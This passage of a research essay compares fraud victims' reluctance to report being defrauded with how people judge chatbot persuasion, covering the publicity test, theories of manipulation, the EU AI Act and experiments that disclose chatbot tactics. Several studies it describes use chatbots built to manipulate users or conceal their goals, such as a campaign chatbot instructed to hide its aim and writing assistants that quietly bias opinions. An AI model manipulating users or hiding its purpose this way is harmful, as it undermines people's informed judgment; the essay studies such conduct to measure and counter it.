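Nobody can check whether a participant in a persuasion experiment is right when she says a chatbot did not influence her, but investigators can sometimes check a person's denial that she was defrauded. Suppose the police raid a fake lottery and find a list of people who each paid a fee to collect a prize. These people clearly would not have paid if they had known the prize didn't exist. Researchers can then telephone them for what sounds like an ordinary consumer survey and ask, among other things, whether they have ever lost money to fraud.

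When a survey asks known fraud victims whether they were defrauded, every "no" is a false negative. In a survey of the general public, errors also run the other way. *The Scope of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) points out that most people in a random sample are not victims, so careless answers and misunderstandings mainly add false reports of fraud. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 2,000 have lost money to fraud, but only 40 of them say so, while 3 per cent of the other 1,900 say yes by mistake. The survey would count 97 victims, close to the true 100, but 57 of those would be false reports and 60 real victims would be missed.

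### Surveys of known victims

Shadel and Pak (2007), in *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, surveyed 80 known victims of lottery fraud and 80 victims of investment fraud, nine of whom had identified themselves. Depending on how the question was phrased, 14 to 56 per cent of the lottery victims and 10 to 20 per cent of the investment victims acknowledged the fraud. In a second survey, 62 per cent of 125 other investment victims acknowledged it when asked a series of increasingly specific questions about investments. Because these were different people, the wording may not explain the whole increase.

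The investment fraud victims understood basic finance better than the people who said they had never been victims, but they were worse at recognising the lines that con men use. Their weaker persuasion knowledge may have made it harder for them to see afterwards that they had been defrauded.

Shadel also worked on a larger study for AARP, an American organisation for older people. In 2010, its interviewers telephoned 723 victims of various frauds and 1,509 members of the general public. According to *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (Senior Housing News, 2011), 37 per cent of the victims over 55 acknowledged being scammed, compared with 56 per cent of the younger ones. Deevy and Beals report that 70 per cent of the lottery victims denied having lost money to a scam.

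These figures may understate how often victims deny having been defrauded. The names came from law enforcement agencies, whose lists included client records from fraudulent businesses and people who had complained. Someone who has complained to the police will probably also admit the fraud to an interviewer. If 20 of every 100 older victims had complained, and all 20 acknowledged the fraud, then only 17 of the other 80 did, or about 21 per cent.

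A newer list avoids this problem because it came from envelopes that postal inspectors had intercepted, not from complaints. *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 934 people on it who had posted money to fraudsters in 2022 or 2023, some of them dozens of times. But only 23 per cent of the people contacted replied, and those who were ashamed or still believed in the prize had the most reason not to. In another survey of mail fraud victims, *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, the researchers had no names and could not tell whether the person who answered was the one who had paid. A woman who said she had never sent money to a lottery might have been telling the truth, because her husband had posted the envelope.

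Researchers can also count victims without asking them anything. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) describes an analysis of databases that inspectors seized from scammers. Such records can show who paid, but not what the victims think of it.

### "Were you a victim of fraud?"

To report having been defrauded, a person must judge that an offer was fraudulent as well as remember paying. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013) reports an online survey of 2,364 people aged 40 or over that asked about fraud both with and without using the word. When asked whether they had ever invested in something fraudulent, defined as someone intentionally giving them false information to get them to invest, 4 per cent said yes and 2 per cent were unsure. The same people read descriptions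 of 11 kinds of offer that are often fraudulent, such as penny stocks and foreign lotteries, but were not labelled as scams. Eleven per cent said they had lost money on at least one.

At least 7 per cent of the sample had therefore lost money on such an offer but did not say yes to the direct question. The foundation calls this an under-reporting rate of over 60 per cent, but some of those people may have answered both questions correctly. A penny stock can collapse even if nobody lied about it. A lottery fee is not an investment, so someone who had paid one could truthfully deny making a fraudulent investment.

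In 2022, AARP surveyed 890 people who had earlier reported spending money in situations that AARP classified as scams, though the earlier survey had not called them that. When asked about scams this time, 81 per cent said they had not lost money to one. The situations included charity appeals and weight-loss products, and a customer who was happy with her diet pills might disagree with AARP's classification.

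Victims were much more likely to acknowledge fraud in an American government survey from 2017. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) describes how interviewers first asked about specific events, such as paying for something that never arrived. Towards the end, they asked those who had described a fraud, "Do you think you were a victim of fraud?" Among victims of prize and grant fraud, 81 per cent said yes, compared with 69 per cent for charity fraud and 32 per cent for fraudulent medical bills. The figure for romance fraud was 66 per cent, but it is based on ten cases at most.

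The first questions help explain these high figures. People counted as victims only if they said they had paid and not received what they were promised, so anyone who had noticed nothing wrong never reached the later question. Those who did reach it had also just spent an interview going over what happened.

Only one of these comparisons was a randomized experiment. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, gave 3,000 adults the same questions about fraud but varied the survey's title, introduction and opening questions. After a neutral introduction, 28 per cent reported a fraud in the past year. When the survey was about crime and began with questions about robbery, assault and break-ins, 24 per cent did. For investment fraud, the figure fell from 14 to 8 per cent. Beals suggests that the earlier questions made people reserve the word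 "fraud" for the most serious cases. Asking about threats and blackmail before asking whether a chatbot was manipulative might lower the manipulation ratings in the same way.

The crime version had a larger effect on people who placed themselves high on a ladder of social status. Their estimated probability of reporting fraud fell from 39 to 23 per cent. Among Black respondents, the probability rose from 26 to 33 per cent. Beals does not know why, and the experiment cannot show which version produced more accurate answers, because nobody had a list of the actual victims.

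Recent estimates also depend on which answers count as reporting fraud. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that about 15 million Americans were victimised in 2025. In a FINRA Foundation poll of 1,004 adults, described in Financial Planning's *Highly confident investors struggle to detect fraud, FINRA finds*, 14 per cent said they had "definitely" or "probably" lost money to fraud in the past year, which would be more than 30 million people. The "probably" option lets people who only suspect fraud report it, although the surveys may differ in other ways too.

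Researchers find more victims by asking about specific events, but they then decide for themselves who was defrauded. In its consumer surveys, the US Federal Trade Commission counts anyone who paid for a government job that never materialised as a victim, whether or not she thinks she was defrauded. That is sensible for measuring fraud, which has a legal definition. It does not show whether a persuadee accepts how someone influenced her, because the researcher applies his own definition to the events she reports instead of asking for her judgment.

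### Four reasons for saying no

Imagine four women who each put $5,000 into the same fake property fund. The first receives forged statements showing that her money is growing and suspects nothing. The second knows that the fund was a fraud and is ashamed. The third knows that her money is gone but thinks the property market fell. The fourth has heard from her bank that the fund is fake, and believes the friendly manager who tells her the bank is mistaken. They might answer a survey like this:

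| | "Were you a victim of fraud?" | "Did you put money into this fund?" | "Did you lose it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned of the fraud | No | Yes | No |
| Knows but is ashamed | No | Perhaps no | Perhaps no |
| Calls it a bad investment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Still trusts the manager | No | Yes | Not yet |

Researchers who ask about losses will identify the third woman but miss the first, who thinks she is making a profit. To identify the first woman, they have to ask about the payment and check independently whether the fund was real. The third woman may have drawn an honest conclusion from what she knows, or she may be justifying herself to protect her self-image.

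For victims who are too ashamed to report a fraud, Deevy and Beals recommend letting people fill in the questionnaire themselves and introducing the question in a forgiving way, for example by mentioning that very intelligent people fall for lottery schemes. If these changes raise the number of reports and more specific questions do not, shame is the more likely explanation for the underreporting. The changes would not help with victims who aren't hiding anything.

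Published explanations often confuse not telling the authorities about a fraud with not telling the interviewer. In the FINRA Foundation's survey, 46 people told interviewers that they had been defrauded but had not reported it. Of these, 27 per cent said they were embarrassed, and 53 per cent said that reporting it would have made no difference. Because they had all acknowledged the fraud in the survey, their reasons can't explain why others denied it. Even among people who called themselves victims in a 2025 AARP survey, only 21 per cent had reported the crime to local law enforcement.

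The known-victim surveys don't show how common each reason for not acknowledging fraud is. Shadel and Pak got 62 per cent of investment victims to acknowledge the fraud, which showed that many such victims know what happened and will say so if the question fits their experience. The other 38 per cent could be ashamed, unaware, forgetful or still waiting for their money.

### Victims who reject the warning

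A 75-year-old woman in Singapore sent about S$600,000 to a man who had told her online that he was Elon Musk and needed help to save his business. The news site Mothership (2026) reports that she kept paying for three to four years and stopped only when the police restricted her access to her bank accounts. If a researcher had asked her during those years whether she had lost money to fraud, she would presumably have said that she was helping Musk.

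The police acted under a law that came into force in July 2025. Singapore Law Watch describes it as aimed at people who insist that nobody is scamming them despite evidence to the contrary. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that when parliament passed the law, a minister cited a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover. The police had issued 12 restriction orders by mid-February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Because an order is a last resort, that number is a poor measure of how many people reject warnings.

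Telling victims about a fraud doesn't make their judgments informed if they don't believe what they are told. If the police tell a woman that her lover does not exist and she doesn't believe them, her approval of him still rests on his story. Researchers should therefore ask participants whether they believe the debriefing before asking what they think of the chatbot. Most people will probably believe a researcher about a chatbot they first used ten minutes earlier, but someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year may trust it more than the researcher.

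### From fraud to persuasion experiments

Fraud victims and experiment participants are in different circumstances, which affects how readily they report being influenced. The table shows whether each difference should make such reports more or less common in an experiment than in a survey of fraud victims.

| In the experiment | Reports of influence |
|---|---|
| The participant has lost little or nothing and faces little stigma | More |
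| She has known the persuader for minutes, not months or years | More |
| Researchers ask her the same day, before she forgets | More |
| Calling a chatbot manipulative accuses nobody of a crime | More |
| Researchers explain the tactics to her | More, after the debriefing |
| No missing prize or empty account alerts her to the influence | Fewer, before the debriefing |
| She has no refund or prosecution to hope for | Fewer |

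Most of the differences make study participants more likely than fraud victims to report what happened, especially after a debriefing, when a participant has little to lose by admitting that a chatbot influenced her. AARP's finding that only 37 per cent of older victims said they were defrauded therefore doesn't imply that only 37 per cent of manipulated participants will say they were manipulated. Before the debriefing, participants could be either more or less likely than fraud victims to report it. A lottery fraud victim eventually notices that no prize has come, but a participant whose opinion of a policy has shifted has no comparable sign that something is wrong. Participants may also keep quiet about what they noticed to avoid spoiling the study.

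Some fraud victims report what happened to them but do not call it fraud, and people who have been manipulated may do the same. A customer may remember that a chatbot criticised every book except the one she chose, and still answer no when asked whether it manipulated her. Researchers could ask people both what happened and whether they were manipulated, much as the government fraud survey did, and report the answers separately.

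Researchers could also borrow the known-victim design by surveying a persuasive chatbot's customers some weeks later about shopping in general. But a list of customers is a less reliable record of who was manipulated than a list of people who paid a fake lottery is of who was defrauded. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about 44 per cent of the people who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot would have chosen one anyway, assuming the persuasion put nobody off. Those people could truthfully say that the sales pitch had made no difference.

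## The publicity test: would the influence survive disclosure?

Fraud victims and chatbot users can both misjudge what has happened to them. We can avoid relying on their hindsight by asking what would have happened if the persuader had told them everything beforehand. Under the *publicity test*, influence is legitimate only if the persuader could disclose it and it would still work, or people would still accept it.

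### From Kant to nudges

Immanuel Kant proposed the test for politics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind the action, is incompatible with publicity. In one of his examples, a large state wants to annex a small neighbour that divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, it would fail, because the small states would unite or rival powers would compete to take the neighbour themselves. Kant took this as a sign that the policy is unjust.

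A maxim can pass the publicity test and still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce his plans without endangering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) also points out that Kant's general argument seems to be about whether an ideal, rational public would accept a maxim, but his examples are about whether announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose. If the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, yet a rational public would have no reason to think the raid unjust.

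The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in 1874, that secrecy could sometimes make an action right. A few justified lies might do no harm, but if everyone accepted such lies as legitimate, people would become less reluctant to lie.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required people choosing the principles of a just society to assume that everyone would know those principles. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein credit him with the publicity principle, which they use to rule out any policy that a government would not be "able or willing to defend publicly to its own citizens". One of their reasons is that a government that breaks the rule risks embarrassment if the policy comes to light, but they give more weight to respect for citizens.

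Their rule is about whether a government could defend a nudge, not whether the nudge would still work once people knew about it. A school could defend putting fruit at eye level in its cafeteria, even if students would take less fruit after reading a notice about it. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that the rule is too weak to protect people from illegitimate manipulation by the state.

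### Still working and still acceptable

The test therefore has two versions, which can give different results. Suppose a persuader uses a tactic to lead a woman to a belief or decision.

- *Effectiveness version:* the influence is legitimate only if the tactic would still lead her there if she knew who the persuader was, what he wanted and that he was using the tactic.
- *Acceptance version:* the influence is legitimate only if she would accept his using the tactic on her if she knew the same facts.

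Researchers can test the effectiveness version, which predicts behaviour, by telling a random half of the participants about the tactic. The acceptance version predicts a verdict, and a persuadee's informed judgment after a debriefing comes close to that verdict, although a persuadee is not Kant's ideal, rational public.

### Disclosing a type of tactic or each use of it

Neither version specifies how much the persuader has to disclose. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) imagines a government that fights obesity by inserting pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Thaler and Sunstein object to subliminal images even if the government announces that it uses them, because nobody could monitor the images. But a government can also announce that it uses nudges, so a general announcement doesn't explain why nudges would be acceptable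 and subliminal images would not.

Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency. *Type* transparency means that the government says it uses a certain kind of technique. *Token* transparency means that people can recognise each particular use. Putting carrots first in a cafeteria line is token transparent because students can see the order, but a hidden picture isn't, because viewers can't see it without special equipment.

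A sign next to the carrots would be the most thorough form of token transparency, but Bovens thinks nudges of this kind work best "in the dark". He therefore asks only that a watchful person could, in principle, recognise each use and the intention behind it. This protects people who never agreed to be nudged, even if a majority voted for a government that promised to use nudges. It also lets anyone object publicly if the government goes too far.

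Hansen later proposed a similar standard in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, in which a nudge is non-transparent if the people it affects can't work out who is behind it, what it is for or how it works. But transparency is different from being easy to resist. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge that isn't transparent. For instance, a student who dislikes carrots will walk past them whether or not she knows why they were put there.

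For a chatbot, a notice saying "this assistant may try to persuade you" gives type transparency, and a flag on each manipulative message gives token transparency. Bovens's compromise is harder to apply. A user who pays attention can recognise a guilt trip in the chat window. But if a chatbot uses a model of each user's personality to choose arguments likely to persuade her, she would have to see other people's conversations to discover that it does this. In that respect, its selection of arguments is more like the hidden picture than the row of carrots.

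### What follows if manipulation depends on hiding

Much of the appeal of the effectiveness version comes from a short argument:

1. Manipulation depends on hiding.
2. Influence that depends on hiding fails when someone discloses it.
3. So influence that fails under disclosure is manipulation.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two claims. If they are true, all manipulation fails under disclosure, so any influence that survives disclosure is not manipulation. But influence that fails might not be manipulation either, just as not everyone who avoids security cameras is a thief. The conclusion requires a further premise, that *only* manipulation depends on hiding.

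Kant's principle supports the opposite inference. He treated failing the test as proof of injustice, but did not treat passing it as proof of justice. To draw conclusions from both results, an evaluator must assume that manipulation always depends on hiding and that no other influence does. The cases in the table cast doubt on both assumptions.

| Case | Would it still work if disclosed? | Would the person still accept it? |
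|---|---|---|
| Friends plan a surprise party | No | Yes |
| A patient in a drug trial feels better after taking a placebo | Perhaps not | Yes, if she agreed to the trial |
| A cigarette company anonymously publishes a sound argument against a tax | Perhaps not | Perhaps |
| A father makes his daughter feel guilty about a trip | Yes | No |
| A teenager nags his mother for a phone | Yes | No |
| A hairdresser flatters a customer who sees through it | Yes | Yes |

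### Influence that fails without being manipulation

A surprise party fails the effectiveness version because telling the guest of honour would ruin the surprise. She would normally accept the secrecy, so the party passes the acceptance version. If her friends lie to get her to the restaurant, they mislead her, and on a broad definition they manipulate her. Failing the effectiveness version would then be a sign of manipulation, but not of anything she would object to.

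In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A patient's expectation of getting better may ease her symptoms, and telling her which pill she has could remove that effect. But she agreed to the trial knowing that she might get a placebo. In Bovens's terms, the researchers disclosed the type of influence and hid the token with her permission. Consent to a type of influence can therefore be enough when people know what they are agreeing to and why the details must stay secret. A line about persuasion in a chatbot's terms of service would rarely meet that condition.

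The cigarette company's argument is the hardest of these cases for an evaluator. Suppose the company argues that a higher tax would increase smuggling, and a reader is convinced until she learns who wrote the argument. If she can check every step herself, she has no reason to reject it, as with an AI-written argument about teachers' pay, though the company's motive is a good reason to look for omissions. If she had to take the smuggling figures on trust, she is right to become less confident. Disclosure reduces the company's influence in both cases, but that influence depended on misplaced trust only in the second.

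The same distinction matters for a chatbot with a concealed aim. Akbulut and colleagues treat transparent goals as part of rational persuasion, so on their account a chatbot that hides its goal isn't engaged in rational persuasion, however good its arguments. But a user who learns of the goal and rejects everything the chatbot told her could be discarding good evidence.

Disclosure can change behaviour in different directions. Bovens describes people who readily add an expensive radio to a new car, but would never spend as much on the same radio a day later. When someone points out the inconsistency, some decide not to buy the radio with the car, while others conclude they might as well buy it the next day. Both groups are correcting themselves, but only the first group's change would count as evidence that the original influence did not survive disclosure.

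### Manipulation that passes

In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing, so explaining it to her would change little. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses this case and several others to argue that manipulation can be open. In one, an office worker competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and is open about wanting her to relapse. In another, a marketing expert who has never planned to have children sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows how the targeting works and why the companies use it, but she still starts to doubt her decision.

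Nagging passes the effectiveness version for much the same reason. The mother knows her son wants a phone and gives in because she is tired of hearing about it. Both she and Janice could reasonably object to their treatment, so the acceptance version would give a better result. Flattery can pass both versions, since a customer may know that her hairdresser compliments everyone but still enjoy the compliments and leave a larger tip.

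Some philosophers would say that a customer who understands the flattery and enjoys it isn't being manipulated. If they're right, the test gives the correct answer here. How many of the test's apparent mistakes are real therefore depends on whether manipulation has to be hidden.

### Hidden influence, indifference and mistakes

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. On their account, the persuadee isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Once she knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take that into account like any other fact. If she still can't resist, they call the influence coercion, and if she could resist but doesn't, they say bad reasons have persuaded her. They would therefore deny that Janice's father manipulates her.

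Susser and his co-authors' account seems to support the publicity test, but some hidden influence would also work in the open. In one of their examples, a woman who worries about her weight plans an evening of drinking. Her friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she decides not to drink. Susser and his co-authors call this manipulation, although she might well have made the same decision if her friends had sent her the articles openly. So on their account, hidden influence can be manipulation even if it would have survived disclosure.

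The effectiveness version fits a narrower account better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that Alan Strudler considers it enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". On this account, if an influence would fail once disclosed, that would be good evidence of manipulation, though the surprise party would count as manipulation too. Strudler does not say that all manipulation depends on such unawareness, so passing the test would not rule manipulation out.

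Klenk objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim's response. If a car salesman tries to exploit a customer's pride and she notices, the account implies that he did not manipulate her, even though he would have behaved the same way with a customer who noticed nothing. The account also suggests that victims have a duty to be more vigilant, and that governments could end manipulation by educating the public instead of restraining manipulators. Defenders could reply that an attempt to hide the influence is enough for manipulation, but Susser and his colleagues reject that weaker definition.

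Klenk instead defines manipulation by how the persuader chooses his method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this *careless* influence. He now calls his account the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" wrongly suggested lazy people instead of cunning ones. On this definition, well-meaning parents and nudgers can be manipulators, and Klenk suspects that manipulation is often permissible.

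If Klenk is right, researchers should study the persuader's choices as well as the persuadee's response to disclosure. In the care home example, they could give one version of the chatbot evidence that the father is unsteady on his feet and another evidence that he walks well. If the chatbot warns about the stairs in both cases, it is choosing the warning for its effect, whether or not the stairs are a real danger to him. The daughter's reaction to a disclosure wouldn't reveal this, because the warning can frighten her just as much after she learns why the chatbot gave it.

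Robert Noggle has tried to explain why both hidden tricks and open pressure seem manipulative. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) describes them as one phenomenon despite their apparent differences. His later "Mistake Account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. A trick gives someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt. Pressure gets someone to act against her better judgment, as the mother does when she buys the phone.

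On Noggle's account, the effectiveness version should detect tricks better than pressure. A customer who learns that a deadline is false loses her reason to hurry, but the mother already knows she is making a mistake. Disclosure won't expose every trick either, since Janice's guilt may be excessive and still persist after she recognises what her father is doing. People who yield to pressure also may not always act against their better judgment, since the mother might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

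### Awareness in EU law

The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation even when they are not hidden. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" and those that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that people may be unaware of such techniques, or may be aware of them and still be deceived or unable to control or resist them. A company therefore couldn't make a prohibited technique lawful simply by telling users about it.

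Disclosure could still affect whether the prohibition applies. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and meet the Act's condition on significant harm. These conditions may not be met if a warning restores users' ability to decide and they ignore the sales pitch. But if they read the warning and are still too frightened to refuse, the company can't rely on their awareness as a defence.

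## Experiments that disclose the tactics

Psychologists have long studied *forewarning*, which means telling people that a persuasive message is coming. In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that students warned a few minutes before hearing a message they disagreed with used the time to think of counterarguments, which made the message less persuasive.

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined many such experiments in two meta-analyses. People resisted when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or when the message followed the warning. On less important topics, people who were still waiting for the message shifted their opinions towards its position. Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning can threaten a person's self-image as well as her opinion. Someone who expects to give in may prefer to shift a little beforehand so that she doesn't look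 gullible.

Because of this early shift, researchers have to record opinions before the warning. If a woman's support for a policy is 40, rises to 45 when she reads the warning and reaches 50 after the conversation, a researcher who first measures her support after the warning will miss half the change.

Warnings have done much less to weaken default nudges such as automatic enrolment. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The preselected option still influenced people's choices, whether they were told about it beforehand or told afterwards and allowed to revise their choices. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found that a default amount raised real contributions to climate protection, and that explaining its likely influence or its purpose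 did not significantly reduce the effect.

A default may still work after it is disclosed because it doesn't depend on a false belief. A person with no firm view may leave a pre-ticked box as it is to save effort, or because she takes the default as sensible advice, and she can do either knowing that it was set to influence her.

### The share surviving disclosure

To compare experiments, we can divide the effect with disclosure by the effect without it:

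share surviving disclosure = *D*/*U*,

where *D* is the effect on people who received the disclosure and *U* the effect on people who did not. A share of 100 per cent means that disclosure made no difference, and 0 means that it removed the whole effect.

Most of the AI experiments had no neutral conversation for comparison, so their effects are changes from each person's earlier rating. If a neutral conversation would have changed ratings by *h* points, the correct share is (*D* − *h*)/(*U* − *h*). In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, *D* was 3.3 and *U* was 15.3, which gives 22 per cent if *h* is zero. The share would be 2 per cent if a neutral conversation raised ratings by 3 points, and 34 per cent if it lowered them by 3. The bookshop experiment did have a neutral chatbot, and about 83 per cent of the effect relative to that chatbot survived the warning and "Sponsored" label.

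The share of the effect that remains also describes only the group as a whole. If half the effect remains, half the people may have resisted completely, or everyone may have moved half as far.

### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of disclosure for the same campaign chatbot. One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner during it. The third group's card also said that "this chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not adapt its arguments to the disclosure.

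Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the statement of intent. The effect with the statement of intent was half the effect with no disclosure, though given the sampling error in the reduction, this proportion could be anywhere from about 27 to 65 per cent.

The label made no difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Although 97.8 per cent of participants remembered the label, it gave them little new information, because 98 per cent of people who saw no label also said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but that requirement alone would not have protected these participants.

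Fewer people, 79.1 per cent, remembered the statement of intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the statement reduced the effect by 8.6 points among those who remembered it because they had seen it. If these people would otherwise have moved as far as the average person who saw the label, only about 35 per cent of the effect remained.

The statement of intent also raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the label alone. The average was still about 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, so these participants on average leaned towards disagreeing that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, even though most had read that it would hide its goal. They may have thought that arguing with facts is not manipulation, or that the chatbot was hiding nothing once the card had revealed its goal.

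The disclosure changed people's behaviour more clearly than their judgments. People who saw it were hardly any angrier, but they reported more counterarguing, and 15.5 per cent wrote an explicit objection such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1 per cent of people who saw no disclosure. Participants had to exchange two rounds of messages before they could leave, whereas people who saw a disclosure card in a real campaign might ignore the chatbot altogether.

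### Flagging each tactic

Smith and colleagues called their warning interface DISARM. A tag under each manipulative reply showed whether its pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who opened the reply saw the relevant words highlighted beside an explanation.

After the reveal, participants who had seen flags and those who had not rated the advice again. Among those who had seen flags, only 22 per cent of the effect remained, compared with their own earlier ratings. Their average trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 among those who had seen no flags.

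| Rating of the advice (1–7) | No flags, before reveal | No flags, after reveal | Flags, before reveal | Flags, after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Intend to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The reveal moved the ratings of people who had seen no flags 60 to 85 per cent of the way to those the other group had given before it. The group that had seen flags also became more critical after the reveal, so a gap remained. People in that group knew which sentences to distrust, and the others may have been defending advice they had come to accept. The researchers did not ask about the original belief again after the reveal, so we can't tell whether a late explanation would have reversed the change in belief as effectively as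 the flags prevented it.

Most people who saw the flags did not accuse the chatbot of anything. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages these people sent and found no resistance in 40.5 per cent. People disputed the substance of the advice in another 28.4 per cent and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent. Searching the transcripts for accusations would therefore have missed most of the resistance.

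The flags came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real product would not have. An AI classifier that worked only from the text had an agreement of at most 0.11 with human annotators, close to chance. Flags based on such a classifier would often mark the wrong replies and probably protect people less.

### A writing assistant that resisted the warnings

Warnings failed in experiments with AI writing assistants, which suggest text as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant set up to favour one side influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

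Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal, for example, a participant might type "In my view" and the assistant would finish the sentence with a constitutional argument against executions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. About three quarters of participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

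In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning detectably reduced the shift, measured against opinions they had recorded weeks earlier. But the researchers had divided the participants among several groups, so they could have missed a modest reduction.

One explanation is that the warning was too general. According to Science News, it resembled the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. In Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning at the moment they see a biased suggestion, which is when DISARM displays its flags.

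Even a warning at the right moment may not help if each suggestion looks acceptable. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. A writer who heeds the warning can check every suggestion, accept only those she agrees with, and still end up with a one-sided essay, because the bias lies in which arguments the assistant left out.

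People may also persuade themselves as they write. In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, suggestions during writing shifted opinions more than the same arguments shown beforehand as a list. Dolan adds that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted no suggested words, so copying the assistant's text can't fully explain the shift.

### Warnings about political bias

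A warning can also weaken a persuader that is trying to correct a mistake. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone.

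Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views. The fourth group read a similar warning and facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

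Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points (about 77 per cent as much) after the warning about training data, and by 0.86 points (about 72 per cent as much) after the one that included Altman. After the general caution, it fell about 98 per cent as much as without a warning, according to the regression results in an earlier version, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

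The share of the effect that remains after a warning also depends on which outcome researchers choose. Among people who had strongly agreed with a mistaken belief, 34.4 per cent gave it up completely when given no warning, compared with 22.1 per cent after the warning that mentioned Altman. By this measure, only 64 per cent of the effect remained.

### Why some disclosures work better

The table compares the AI experiments. Except in the writing assistant experiment, the effects are changes from participants' ratings before the conversation, without subtracting the change a neutral conversation would produce.

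| Study | What people learned | When | Effect without and with disclosure | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and hidden aim behind each reply | During the chat | 15.3 and 3.3 points out of 100 | 22% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Goal and instructions | Before, with a banner during the chat | 12.6 and 6.3 points out of 100 | 50% |
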